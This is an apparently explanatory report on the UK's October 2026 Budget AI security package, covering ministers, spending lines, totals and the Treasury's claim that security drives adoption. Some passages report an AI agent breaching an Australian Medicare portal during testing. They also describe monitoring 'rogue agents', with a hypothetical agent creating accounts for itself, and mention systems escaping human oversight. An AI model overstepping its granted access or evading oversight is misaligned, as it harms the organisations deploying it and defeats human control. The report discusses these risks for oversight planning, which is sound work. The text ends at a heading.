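# How the UK government presented its AI security spending in the October 2026 Budget

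## What was announced in October 2026, and who announced it?

In October 2026 the UK government announced new spending on artificial intelligence. Most of it was for security, which meant testing advanced AI models, finding weak points in computer networks and watching for biological threats. HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, announced the first measures, worth more than £600m, on Saturday 24 October in a press release, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), delivered the annual Budget on Wednesday 28 October, and additions that day took the total past £700m. The package consists of the measures from both days.

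### Budgets, and why parts of them come out early

A Budget is the Chancellor's statement to the House of Commons on the economy, taxes and public spending. Chancellors usually give one a year, recently in the autumn. On the same day, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an official but independent forecaster, publishes its forecasts, and the Treasury presents to Parliament the Budget report, a long document that lists the measures and their costs in each year. The 2026 report, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), has ten chapters, with the policy decisions in the seventh.

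MPs debate the Budget speech and then pass the tax changes into law. The Hansard Society's podcast episode *UK Budget explained* covers these stages and how Parliament checks the Chancellor. Ministers settle most departmental budgets separately, in spending reviews that cover several years, and Healey has promised the next one for 2027.

Ministers usually announce some Budget measures before the day itself. Budget day brings dozens of measures at once, and taxes and household bills take most of the headlines, so a welcome but secondary measure can go unnoticed. If the Treasury publishes that measure alone on a quiet weekend, it gets a day's coverage to itself, in the ministers' own words, before anyone outside government can check it against the OBR's forecasts or the costs in the Budget report. Friendly companies and lobby groups can also have their praise ready.

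MPs dislike early disclosure of Budget measures, and they complained when Rishi Sunak's Treasury previewed much of the October 2021 Budget. Westminster Brief's *Financial Statement and Budget Report* quotes the deputy speaker who presides over the Budget rebuking the government in November 2025 for briefing the press beforehand. The deputy speaker called early disclosure "a supreme discourtesy" to the House and cited paragraph 9.1 of the Ministerial Code, under which ministers should make their most important announcements to Parliament first. It is debatable whether an AI package is important enough for this rule to apply. On 24 October the Treasury wrote that the Chancellor would make the announcement the following week, but one paragraph later it wrote that he "has announced" the money.

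The Treasury published the AI announcement on the government's website at six in the morning on 24 October, under the names of three ministers. By contrast, a tax rise on banks was leaked to the press hours before the Budget speech. Healey had until then been known for discretion. On 23 October, *How John Healey clamped down on Treasury speculation* (Alencar, 2026) reported that he had controlled Budget rumours more tightly than his predecessor, Rachel Reeves. After the leak, *Labour's media leaking is corroding parliamentary standards* (Wilson, 2026) asked why anyone else should respect Parliament's rules if Labour did not. By 10 November an inquiry into the leak had begun, according to *Government opens probe into leak of Healey's Budget bank tax hike* (Norman, 2026).

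### The three ministers

Healey had been Chancellor for three months. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and sacked Reeves the same day, BSS reported in *New UK PM names ex-defence secretary as finance minister* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Healey's appointment and Reeves's departure under that date. Healey entered Parliament in 1997 and held junior posts at the Treasury in the 2000s. *How John Healey should approach tax in his first budget* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Government think tank, judged that this experience would not prepare him well for the choices ahead.

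Healey had been Starmer's defence secretary until 11 June, when he resigned over defence funding. He accused the prime minister of being "unable" and the Treasury of being "unwilling" to fund the defence investment plan properly, as Ingham (2026) recalled in *Defence rebel Healey handed No 11 in Burnham's shock first move*. Less than six weeks later he was running the Treasury. The AI package's emphasis on security is consistent with that dispute, but Healey was not the only minister pressing the theme, nor the first to do so that October.

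Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, had succeeded him at the Ministry of Defence. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial appointment* (2026) dates that change to 11 June. Two of the three ministers who put their names to the AI release had therefore run the ministry that summer. Jarvis left it when Burnham took over, and since 21 July he has held a post in both the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business. The government's page for the post, *Minister of State (Security Minister)*, lists cyber security, counter-terrorism and threats from foreign states among his duties.

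Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister and MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, was previously a junior minister for AI and online safety. Burnham promoted him to attend cabinet, the first AI minister to do so, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. The term "cabinet-level" slightly overstates the post, because Narayan attends without the rank of a full cabinet minister, as Ball (2026) pointed out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*.

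He also has no large department of his own. Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created three years before. Science went to an enlarged business department, and cyber security went to the culture ministry, which added "Digital" to its name. SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* says AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, while Ball places the institute in a new department around the prime minister. Officials presented the change as a way to spread technology policy throughout government. Ball worried that Burnham had spread it too thinly for anyone to grasp, and could not tell how much of it the AI minister would oversee from day to day. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic, speaking to SC Media UK, asked more narrowly whether AI and cyber policy can stay coordinated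 when different parts of government hold them. By October, a single announcement about AI and cyber security needed several departments to agree on it, and the Treasury was a natural choice to make it because it was providing the money.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Ministers set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is not a regulator, so a company does not need its permission to release a model, even one that does badly in its tests.

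### From 12 to 28 October

The first of the three dates was Monday 12 October, when Narayan spoke at Base One, an incubator for science and technology companies at Imperial College London, and argued that the whole of society must prepare for AI risks. The Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the renamed culture ministry jointly published the government's measures alongside the speech, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

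The firmest item was an extension of two pilots in which officials had used advanced AI models to look for flaws in government computer systems. The pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. AISI was also evaluating the latest generation of models. Much of the rest described what the government intended to do. Ministers would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI risks, including the risk that an autonomous system escapes human oversight. They would also look at ways to report near misses. AISI and the cyber centre were working out how to respond to an incident involving "agentic" AI, the government's term for systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. The Cabinet Office justified separate plans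 on the grounds that a major incident of that sort could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

The Treasury announced the spending on 24 October. Its release covered a laboratory for biological threats, more funding for AISI, two cyber defence programmes, a larger state fund for investing in UK AI companies, chip design in Edinburgh, an AI centre in Manchester and research into AI's effect on jobs. Healey, Narayan and Jarvis each supplied a statement. Healey gave his Budget speech on 28 October, and the Treasury published the Budget report at 1:30 that afternoon. The main AI measure added that day was a unit to detect and respond to AI systems that act outside their intended controls. It continues the planning for AI agents that the Cabinet Office described on 12 October.

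### A Budget with other worries

AI was never going to dominate this Budget. In his *Budget 2026 speech*, Healey (2026) told MPs that war in the Middle East had pushed oil from around $70 a barrel to well over $100, and that gas prices had nearly tripled since February. Governments across the G7 were also paying more to borrow. HM Treasury's Budget report puts the extra debt interest at an average of £14bn a year compared with the spring forecast, while Healey, more loosely, told MPs that the £14bn was for this year. Either way, one year's extra interest is about twenty times the whole AI package.

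Healey had to meet two fiscal rules by the third year of the forecast: tax receipts must cover day-to-day spending, and government debt must fall as a share of the economy. He met them by using part of the margin that Reeves had left, which still stood at £15bn for 2029–30 on the first rule. He rejected only "broad-based" tax rises, which left room for the tax on banks.

Most of the early argument was about living costs and tax. Unions welcomed a £100 energy payment, while some think tanks complained of missed chances for reform (Green, 2026, *Unions welcome Healey's Budget while think tanks warn of 'missed opportunities'*). Jeremy Hunt, a former Conservative Chancellor, told MPs that Healey had wasted his political capital and that the bank tax could raise mortgage rates (Jones, 2026, *Jeremy Hunt says Healey wasted Budget by putting off hard decisions*). The next day, two economic think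 tanks attacked the spending plans (Alencar, 2026, *Healey under fire as UK faces 'worst decade for living standards'*).

The Treasury summed up the Budget as one to deliver "breathing space today, and fresh hope for the future", and three chapters of the report follow the same scheme: "Breathing space", "Good growth in every postcode" and "Hope for the future". The AI measures fit the last two themes better than the first, since a biosecurity laboratory doesn't lower this winter's gas bills. The Treasury listed national security among the big challenges under hope for the future. It had also promised in the AI release to unlock the opportunities of AI "in every postcode", four days before most people heard the slogan in the speech.

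The Confederation of British Industry (CBI) lobbies for employers across the economy. When Healey was appointed in July, its chief economist, Louise Hellem, asked the government to keep to the fiscal rules, protect capital investment, bring down energy and employment costs, and hold only one Budget or similar event a year. Ingham reported her requests at length, and none of them was about AI. techUK represents a narrower group, the UK's technology companies, some of which stood to win contracts or investment from the package.

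### Framing

Framing a policy means choosing which purpose, benefit or danger to put first when describing it. For example, money to find flaws in a hospital's computers is a defence measure, but it also provides income for cyber security firms and helps hospitals that would like to use AI but still consider it too risky. A minister can truthfully lead with any of the three, and listeners will form different ideas of what the money is for depending on which one they hear first.

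Reeves had put the adoption of AI first. In an advance extract from one of her speeches, which the government published as *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, she promised "the fastest AI adoption in the G7", meaning the use of AI by businesses and public services in their ordinary work. She also warned against leaving the technology to other countries or to a very rich few. Healey kept both themes and mostly changed their order and emphasis. The summary under the headline of his release still begins with opportunity and ends with threats, but the first list of spending below it is headed "AI Security".

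The release presented the spending in three ways, one of which was to treat security as a condition of AI adoption. The Treasury argued that the economy will gain from AI only if infrastructure, public services and firms are resilient, meaning that they can withstand attacks and failures and recover from them, and that the new spending will therefore lead to wider use of AI. Jarvis's statement made a similar case, pairing the opportunities of AI with the need to keep ahead of people who would use it to do harm.

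Healey himself supplied the frame about workers, saying that he shared working people's concerns and offering "a distinctively British approach" that "doesn't leave workers behind". Narayan put the remaining frame, reliance on foreign technology, most bluntly: "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The word "entirely" leaves open how much reliance he would accept.

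## How did the package come to £600m, and then to over £700m?

The package was a mix of different spending items, so the Treasury could present it in several ways. HM Treasury's release opened by promising "hundreds of millions in investment" without giving a total. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the items that morning and got £621m, noting that the government had not presented this as the package's total. Reuters and Sky News reported about £600m. On Budget day, Koopman's *Budget 2026: Healey bets £700m on AI to boost British tech firms* (2026) put the enlarged package at more than £700m.

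The table lists the measures with a fixed price. The last two date from 28 October and the rest from 24 October.

| Measure | Amount | Running total | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £165m | A new AI laboratory (£100m), and better tracking of dangerous pathogens and medicines against them (£65m) |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120m | £285m | More testing of advanced AI models, research on their risks and work on technical standards |
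| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | £355m | AI tools that look for weak points in computer systems across infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | £415m | AI agents for the UK's cyber defences, with £25m of the money going to a challenge fund for UK firms |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | £475m | Direct state investment in UK AI companies, now including robotics and advanced manufacturing |
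| Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme | £60m | £535m | Contracts for UK AI start-ups to build and test products for public services |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | £565m | Help for local businesses and AI skills for workers, through regional mayors' authorities |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m over three years | £588m | Study of AI's effects on productivity and jobs |
| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | £606m | Skills in designing chips |
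| AI challenge prize | £15m | £621m | Prize money for an AI competition |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | £661m | Detecting and responding to AI systems that act outside their intended controls |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | £685m | Better protection for hospitals, schools and councils |

### The sum on 24 October

The biosecurity initiative, AISI, the NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield add up to £415m. Adding the measures from the Sovereign AI Fund to the chip academy brings the total to £606m. EconoTimes' total of £621m is £15m higher because it includes the challenge prize. Both totals are consistent with "more than £600m".

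Security therefore took about two thirds of the money. Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m* (2026), which reproduced a Sky News report, described the whole £600m as defence against AI threats, overstating the security spending by about £185m. The security and business support categories also overlap slightly. The Cyber Shield's £25m challenge fund supports business as much as defence, and some of the procurement money, which the Treasury counts as help for British firms, may well pay for military and cyber security work.

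The sum excludes the companies' contributions. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in services, mostly prepaid use of their models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) adds this to the £100m of government money and gives the laboratory's total backing as up to £300m.

The published lists give no figure for at least one promise, the AI centre in Manchester. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a branch of the National Cyber Security Centre that will train the government's own cyber and AI specialists. Training specialists costs money, so either the Manchester centre's budget is included in another line or the true total is higher. The Treasury's promise of chip design in Edinburgh presumably refers to the £18m academy.

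### The £10m a year for research on jobs

The table leaves out the Treasury's promise of £10m a year, with no end date, to study how AI will change jobs and industry, because it is a yearly rate. This work closely resembles that of the AI Economics Institute. AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* reports that when Reeves announced the institute in March, she tasked it with monitoring AI's effects on productivity and the jobs market. The Treasury may therefore have described the same money twice.

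The institute's £23m over three years is about £7.7m a year, so it cannot include the £10m a year. The £10m a year could still include the institute's money, since three years of it would make £30m, enough to cover the institute and leave £7m for other research. But Stan gives the institute's £23m "plus" the £10m a year, and EconoTimes also lists them separately. Both worked from the government's announcements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent sources. Still, theirs is the natural reading, and the two sums are probably separate. EconoTimes left the £10m a year out of its total. That was sensible, because an annual amount cannot be added to a total until we know how many years it will run.

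### What the security lines buy

The biosecurity laboratory, the largest single project, will be an independent non-profit organisation outside government. The Cabinet Office wants it to find emerging biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It will also work with the medicines regulator on how to regulate AI-designed drugs. A scientific advisory committee will support it, but the government has yet to give details. Officials took AISI as a model and want the laboratory to recruit from industry and universities and have enough autonomy to work at a company's pace. They also hope for philanthropic money later.

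The other £65m of the biosecurity initiative strengthens surveillance and pays for countermeasures against "priority pathogens". The Treasury's description of this part does not mention AI. The initiative involves the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, all of which would have work to do on disease outbreaks even if language models did not exist. The Cabinet Office argues that capable AI systems could make it easier to cause harm with biology, and the laboratory's remit covers such threats, but it also covers ordinary outbreaks. Much of the £165m is for pandemic preparedness, including some work that will use AI as a tool. That may be an excellent use of the money, but it means the Treasury's list counts the use of AI for protection as "AI security", along with protection against AI.

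AISI's £120m fits the plain meaning of the phrase more closely, because it pays for more of the institute's existing work on the risks of AI itself and for technical standards to reduce those risks.

The NERV Centre will use AI tools to look for security flaws that attackers could exploit in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It appears to be a larger, permanent version of the pilots that the Cabinet Office extended on 12 October, although those covered only government systems. Recent events helped make the case for it. Stan reports that, in the week before the announcement, a set of flaws known as PHP2Shell had forced government websites across Europe offline, and Narayan had told the BBC that AI searches had found 500 new flaws in some public bodies' systems.

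Repairing a flaw is harder than finding it, though, and the repair is often to an old system that a hospital or water company cannot switch off. According to SecurityWeek, AI has cut the time it takes to discover a vulnerability from weeks to minutes, and attackers can find and target flaws far faster than defenders can patch them. A centre that only produced lists of flaws would add to the backlog of repairs.

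According to SecurityWeek, the National Cyber Shield would use teams of AI agents to play both attacker and defender, find and repair weaknesses automatically, and detect and contain breaches. The agents would work across the boundaries between government and outside organisations. This is an ambitious design for £60m, of which £25m goes to the challenge fund, leaving £35m for everything else. Part of the £35m will pay for working out the terms of a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms can try out products under a regulator's supervision before the usual rules apply in full. The Treasury has not yet promised to set up the sandbox.

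Stan points out that the Treasury gave no date for deploying the cyber tools and did not explain how far they would act without human oversight. Oversight matters more for the Cyber Shield than for the NERV Centre, because an agent that mistakenly "repairs" a working system in a power station could cause an outage, while a tool that wrongly reports a flaw wastes an engineer's time.

### The additions on Budget day

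Healey told MPs on 28 October that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI". The £40m National Agentic Security Unit is the measure that best fits this remark. According to Koopman, the unit will develop ways to monitor rogue agents and deal with incidents as businesses and public services use more agents.

In the October 24 list, AISI examines models, the NERV Centre looks for flaws in computer systems generally, and the Cyber Shield uses agents as defenders. The new unit instead treats the agent itself as the possible source of trouble, even when its owner means no harm. Suppose a council gives an agent access to its payment system to chase late invoices, and the agent starts creating accounts for itself to work faster. Someone needs to notice and stop it, even though no criminal has broken in and the software has no flaw of the usual kind.

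To do that, the unit will need information it does not automatically have. The organisation that runs an agent and the company that supplies the model hold the records of what the agent did. Money can pay for analysts and monitoring software, but access to those records and any power to order a shutdown depend on voluntary agreements or on law. The Cabinet Office had already said on 12 October that it would look at the reporting of near misses, which would be one way to get the information. It is still unclear which department will run the unit and what it may compel a private company to do.

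The other addition is £24m to improve cyber security across public services, including hospitals, schools and local authorities. This is a small sum for so many institutions, since England alone has roughly 24,000 schools, which would get about £1,000 each even if they received all of it. Koopman also reports that ministers will consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at source, a measure with no spending figure attached. If suppliers had to pay for the damage that insecure products cause, the effect on hospitals and schools could easily be larger than that of the £24m, though a consultation is only an early step towards a law.

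The two additions come to £64m and bring the running total to £685m, which leaves over £15m of Koopman's "more than £700m" unaccounted for.

The research on jobs most likely fills the gap. Three years at £10m a year would add £30m, for a total of £715m. This would be mild evidence that the research money is separate from the AI Economics Institute's £23m. If the research money included that £23m, only £7m would be left to add, and the total would be £692m. But this explanation rests on arithmetic alone, and other items could fill the gap just as well. The Manchester centre must cost something, and Healey also unveiled a data centre deal that day, which may involve public money. The total may also exclude the £24m, which is for cyber security in general. In that case the known lines add up to only £661m, and it would take four years of the jobs research to pass £700m.

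So "over £700m" is plausible, and the published lines account for nearly all of it, but nobody can rebuild it exactly from them.

### How much of the money is new?

Money can be new to the body that receives it without adding to public spending, for example if a department moves £60m from a training scheme to an AI fund. Ministers can also announce the same sum more than once, at the planning stage and again at the launch. Each budget line in the package therefore needs checking for money that was reallocated or already announced, and the results differ between lines.

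The Treasury called AISI's £120m "additional", though the size of the increase depends on how many years it covers. The 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240m as part of £2bn for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so the October money adds half as much again. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29, which makes the £240m roughly £80m a year. If AISI spends the extra £120m over the same three years, its annual budget rises by about £40m. If the money stretches into the 2030s, the yearly increase is much smaller, and some of it will only cover what the next spending review would have had to fund anyway. The original £240m also went to the science and technology department that Burnham has since abolished, which will make the money harder to follow.

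The Treasury again used the word "additional" for the Sovereign AI Fund's £60m, a modest increase of 12 per cent on the £500m the fund began with. Civil Service World reported "up to £500 million" for a Sovereign AI Unit in the 2025 review. In March 2026 Reeves presented a £500m Sovereign AI Fund as part of a "record package", in the announcement *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, and the fund opened in April. The two £500m sums are very probably the same money, but the £60m appears to be in addition to it.

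The procurement scheme is the doubtful case. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* shows that it was already a £100m scheme when Healey launched its first competitions on 31 August, at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina. The state acts as an early customer. Start-ups compete to solve a problem that a department has set, receive some of the money in advance if they need it, and keep the rights to what they invent. The first four competitions covered NHS productivity, more efficient use of computing power, AI for the armed forces, and tools for testing the security of AI agents.

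October's £60m could raise that scheme to £160m, or it could be part of the £100m. Press reports do not make clear which. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, writes of "a further £60m" for the scheme, but in a list of spending "further" may just mean "next". Stan writes "£60m more" for the Sovereign AI Fund but only "£60m" for the scheme, which weakly suggests that the scheme's £60m is part of the £100m. If it is, the new money announced on 24 October falls from £621m to £561m, and the headline figure of "more than £600m" is wrong.

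Plans for two other items were public before the Budget. The Cyber Shield plan was public by July. The AI Economics Institute dated from March, and in August Healey offered to open it to cooperation with other G7 countries. The £60m and £23m for them may still have been new in October, since a government can announce a body long before it decides what to spend on it. The biosecurity laboratory and the agentic security unit look like new projects as well as new spending lines.

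It is harder to determine whether any of this raises total public spending. HM Treasury's Budget report describes all policy in the Budget as "fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031–32. That claim covers the Budget as a whole, and it would be just as true if departments had to find some of the AI money by giving up other plans. This is a real risk because budgets are tight. *Public service spending* (Snape, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) two weeks before the Budget, found that growth in departmental spending was slowing while ministers added new ambitions. So a new laboratory may well displace other plans without the government announcing it.

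The most serious gap in the figures is that neither EconoTimes nor Stan gives a period for any fixed sum except the institute's, which covers three years. The £685m of known measures would come to about £228m a year over three years, or £137m a year over five. When a minister quotes only the total, the annual spending is left unclear.

Independent analysts focused on larger parts of the Budget, and no outside costing of the AI lines has come to light. The IFS's first response covered the forecast and the major policy announcements (Wernham 2026, in *Autumn Budget 2026*). The Institute for Government's *John Healey's underwhelming budget punts big decisions into 2027* (2026) warned that the Chancellor's short-term giveaways could not go on indefinitely. Ministers' next chance to set yearly budgets for AISI, the laboratory and the new cyber bodies will be the 2027 spending review.

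## Why did the Treasury say that security spending would lead to more use of AI?

In two sentences above its list of security measures, HM Treasury explained how the package, which included a laboratory for diseases and a centre for finding software flaws, would contribute to growth. It wrote that the gains from AI "will only be realised if" the country is resilient, and that the package would also give investors and innovators "confidence to build here" and help to drive adoption.

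Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The UK will get the economic gains from AI only if its infrastructure, services and firms can withstand cyber attacks, biological threats and new dangers that AI makes possible.
2. The new spending makes them better able to withstand them.
3. Greater resilience gives investors and innovators the confidence to build in the UK.
4. With that confidence in place, businesses and public services use more AI.
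5. Wider use brings growth.

The Treasury listed confidence and AI adoption as effects of the package, but left readers to infer that confidence leads to adoption. That link is doubtful, because the people who invest in AI companies are mostly not the people who decide whether, say, a haulage firm uses AI. The Treasury may have meant, more directly, that managers who worry less about attacks use more AI, and that investment is a separate benefit. That claim is easier to defend, and researchers can test it by surveying businesses.

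The claims also vary in strength. The word "only" makes one of them very strong, because it means there can be no gain without resilience. The promise to "help drive" adoption is modest, and could be met if a few hundred more firms adopted AI because of the spending.

### Confidence in what?

Before Burnham became prime minister, ministers were already arguing that safety would give people the confidence to use AI. In June, the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) answered eight people whom ministers had appointed to plan the spread of AI through their industries. It said, "Safe, trusted AI is critical to widespread adoption." Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, wrote in her foreword that AI would spread widely only "if people have the confidence this technology is safe" and if they had support through the changes it brings.

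Kendall was writing about the safety of the technology itself. Her department's remedy was assurance, meaning independent checks that an AI system behaves safely, fairly and as its maker intends. It set up a consortium to develop guidance and make AI assurance a recognised profession. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) described assurance as part of the infrastructure that lets businesses, investors and the public adopt AI with confidence.

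In October the Treasury was writing mainly about protecting the country from attackers, germs and software that escapes human control. A better defended power grid does not reassure a shop owner who doubts that a chatbot will quote the right refund policy. The October measure closest to Kendall's meaning is the funding for the AI Security Institute, part of which pays for testing models and writing technical standards. By November business writers were using both ideas together. The British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026), with a foreword by Narayan, has a part called "How to scale with trust and resilience", and its last chapter is by the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre.

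### Reeves's route to the same goal

Rachel Reeves also used the word "confidence", but she was talking about regulation. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, delivered in June, she said, "Businesses need confidence to invest and deploy AI at scale." Firms did not know which rules applied to AI, so she launched the AI Growth Lab, an advisory service in which regulators explain how existing rules apply to new uses, starting with legal services.

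She named three barriers to adoption: regulatory uncertainty, access to good data, and the difficulty of turning inventions into commercial products. She mentioned cyber security briefly near the end, telling the audience that "every business must play its part". She also promised a National Cyber Action Plan later that month. Four months later, Narayan was promising to publish a plan of the same name "soon", according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

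The June funding was based on the same diagnosis. Ministers ringfenced more than £200m for skills, local communities and industry. Businesses and British AI suppliers could also apply jointly to a £100m fund to try out advanced tools in live operations. techUK saw a deliberate shift in the government's agenda "from ambition to adoption".

In March, Reeves set the UK the aim of having the fastest AI adoption in the G7 (*UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*). Anyone can check progress, at least roughly, by comparing the UK with the other six countries. In July 2026, the ONS, the UK's official statistics agency, cited research that put the share of workers using AI at about 36% in the UK and 43% in the United States, with lower rates in France, Germany and Italy (*Artificial intelligence in UK businesses*). Healey's two sentences on security and adoption contain no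 such target, which makes it harder to say later whether the spending worked.

Healey kept much of Reeves's approach. He still wanted wider use of AI in order to raise growth, he kept the AI Economics Institute, and in August he opened the competitions that bring AI start-ups into public services. But Reeves had mostly tried to remove obstacles that firms complained about, while Healey put most of the new money into protecting firms from harm. His package included £30m for local AI partnerships, a measure closer to her approach, compared with £415m for security.

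### The summer that changed the emphasis

The threat had become much easier to picture since Reeves spoke. During 2026, several of the most advanced AI models broke into the systems of real organisations, including governments, while developers were testing the models. An OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that months had passed before anyone detected and disclosed the breach. She also argued that mandatory reporting of such incidents would do little unless organisations could see what their agents were doing in real time.

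Around the time of his speech on 12 October, Narayan warned that a major attack like the Australian one was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

Narayan's (2026) speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, was mostly about the duties of the state. He began with the factory inspectorate of 1833, created after Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills but had nobody to enforce them. The first four inspectors had thousands of mills to cover. He concluded that protection takes institutions with real expertise as well as laws, and presented AISI as one. He also mentioned the alarming predictions that AI companies and their employees had made in recent weeks, and said the public was right to expect the government to take them seriously.

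He said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time it took to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. He, Jarvis and the cyber minister would lead the use of advanced AI to find further weaknesses before attackers did. He added that AISI had resumed testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muncaster reported that the Trump administration had earlier blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing them.

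In that day's press release, the Cabinet Office made the argument about adoption only briefly and only for the public sector. It wrote that extending the two pilots of AI in cyber defence would reduce risk in the short term and "support longer-term adoption across the public sector". Twelve days later, the Treasury made the same argument about businesses and the whole economy. In the Cabinet Office's press release, Narayan also told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." That is sensible advice, but if companies follow it, British firms may have less AI to adopt, at least for a while.

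The PHP2Shell flaws then took European government websites offline in the week before the Treasury's announcement. Stan reported that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, called it "a stark reminder" that AI exposes weaknesses in digital systems and gives attackers new ways to exploit them. Narayan told the BBC that week about 500 new flaws in public bodies' systems. The pilots produced a thousand or so potential vulnerabilities, and Muncaster reports 400 from earlier government hackathons. The three counts may well overlap, so adding them could count some flaws twice.

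These events make a good case for spending on cyber security, but they are weaker evidence that the spending will increase the use of AI. If every public body stopped using AI, the 500 flaws would still be there, and attackers with AI could still find them. Firms that don't use AI need protection from those attackers as much as firms that do.

The Treasury is right in one narrow sense. The NERV Centre and the National Cyber Shield will run on AI, so paying for them directly increases the public sector's use of it, even if nobody feels more confident. But the Treasury promised adoption "across businesses and public services", and whether the spending achieves that depends on what is stopping them from adopting AI now.

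### What firms say is stopping them

The fullest evidence comes from the government itself. For DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, which the former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned, researchers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Only 16% were using AI, another 5% planned to, and 80% did neither. The researchers then asked all of them what prevented them from adopting AI, or had done so in the past:

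| Reason | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| No use for AI identified | 71% |
| Limited skills, expertise or knowledge | 60% |
| Lack of tools or platforms for developing models | 48% |
| Projects too complex or hard to integrate | 29% |
| Unclear or uncertain regulation | 28% |
| Cost too high | 23% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% |
| Data too complex | 21% |

Security is missing from the table because the survey's published list of reasons has no category for it, so its absence is weak evidence of how many firms worry about it. When the researchers asked the 700 businesses already using AI what held back wider use, 2% mentioned confidentiality or data protection. Respondents seem to have given that answer unprompted, so the figure probably understates the concern.

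In the 100 longer interviews that followed, data security was among the challenges businesses mentioned most often when asked about using AI safely. Some said it had stopped them, but most said their doubts about trust had neither prevented nor delayed their use of AI. Their fears were often about information leaking through the AI tool. A large retailer in London, for example, worried about keeping its data and intellectual property inside the organisation. A national centre that scans for software flaws will not detect an employee pasting a client's file into a chatbot.

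More recent figures show a similar pattern. In June 2026 the ONS received 38,637 responses to its business survey, a response rate of 26.7%. Among firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barriers to adopting AI in the previous three months. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, reaching about 18% among firms with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7% and 14% of firms cited cost, depending on their size. The ONS does not list security among the main barriers.

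The same survey gives reason to doubt the word "only" in the Treasury's argument. The share of these firms using AI rose from around 12% in late 2023 to around 35% in June 2026, before the government had announced any of the October money. Adoption can therefore almost triple without the package, though firms may not keep ignoring the danger.

Two other surveys give the Treasury's claim more support. DSIT's *Insights from the UK innovation diffusion and adoption survey* drew on 4,595 responses from businesses about 20 technologies. Data privacy and security was the second most common barrier, named by 17%, just behind regulation at 19%. However, the question covered far more than AI, and for every factor listed, more businesses saw a help than a hindrance. techUK's *Major barriers to AI adoption remain for UK businesses despite growing demand* (2025) reports a poll of more than 1,000 IT decision-makers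 by the technology company ANS and the pollster YouGov. Expertise was the top barrier overall at 35%, followed by cost at 30%, but among larger businesses 31% named data security. ANS sells IT services, so it has some interest in which problems its customers worry about.

Large firms worry about security more than small ones do, but they also use AI more. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 41% of businesses that handled digitised data used AI, compared with 82% of the large ones. If fear of attack were a major obstacle, the most worried firms would probably use AI less. More likely, large firms worry more because they discover security problems once they start using AI seriously, or because they already had security staff to point them out. Better security might still help these firms use AI more.

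Small firms do mention trust, which is broader than security. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports a 2026 survey of 1,320 micro and small businesses, in which 21% used AI regularly and cost, skills and trust held the others back. In DSIT's interviews, businesses that did not use AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they did not understand how it would work for them. A demonstration in a similar firm, which several of them asked for, would probably help them more than a cyber defence programme.

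The ONS found that 55% of workers were using AI for work or education in May and June 2026, while only 35% of businesses reported using it. Distrust is evidently not stopping most workers from using AI, but this is poor evidence that they trust it, because people often use tools they don't fully trust.

### Where the Treasury's case is stronger

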